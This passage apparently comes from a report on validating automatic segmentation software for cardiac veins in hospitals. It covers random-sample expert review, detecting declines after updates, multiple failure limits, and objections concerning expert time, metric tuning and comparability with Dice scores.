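Automatic checks can select suspicious masks for review, but a hospital that reviews only those won't learn how many bad masks the checks miss. An expert also needs to review a random sample. At 25 patients a month, the sample would reach 300 after a year, enough to put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1% if none failed and conditions stayed the same.

Monthly samples can also detect a sudden decline in performance. If a scanner upgrade raised the failure rate to 10%, a sample of 25 would have a 93% chance of containing at least one failure. At a rate of 5%, the chance would be 72%, so a smaller decline might take two or three months to detect. The hospital should decide in advance how many failures will lead it to stop using the software or require a manual outline for every patient.

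Clinicians' corrections are another useful source of data, since the software can record which part of the mask they changed. But these records include only the errors that someone noticed. An updated model may make different errors, so it needs a new test, and any automatic check needs to be recalibrated.

### Objections to a longer test

The most practical objection is the amount of expert time required. Fan's team needed about 15 minutes to analyse a patient by hand, so 300 patients would take one expert 75 hours, or 150 hours in total if two experts each analysed every patient. That is a lot for an academic group, but modest for a company selling a medical product. Counting veins and marking the valve plane takes much less time than drawing a full outline, so a developer could do this for all 300 patients and draw complete masks for only 50. Results that depend on complete masks would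 then be less precise, because they would come from the smaller group.

Using several limits gives a model more ways to fail. If it breaks each of five independent limits in 1% of patients, it will break at least one in 4.9% of patients. It also lets developers with a dozen results emphasise the ones that look good. Defining in advance what counts as a failed case addresses this second problem, since it gives only one main result. But it treats a vein cut 7 mm out of place the same as a missing vein, so the developer should also report how often each limit was broken. The limits are partly a matter of judgement, as is any minimum Dice. Publishing each patient's measurements would let readers apply their own limits.

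Developers will also tune their models to whatever the test measures. If that makes a model better at finding veins, patients benefit. Maier-Hein and colleagues argue that the clinical problem should determine the metric, which can then guide the loss function used in training. But a model could find every vein by labelling too many, so the plan includes a count of invented veins. A model could also learn the habits of the experts who made the reference. Keeping the test scans secret and using experts from another hospital would make both problems easier to detect.

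Papers would become harder to compare if each used its own tests. They can avoid this by continuing to report Dice, and *Metrics Reloaded* allows secondary metrics for this reason. Two Dice scores are already hard to compare when the teams cut the veins at different lengths or tested different patients, so less comparability would be lost than it seems. Where privacy rules allow, publishing the model's masks alongside the reference masks would let other researchers recalculate any score with the same software.
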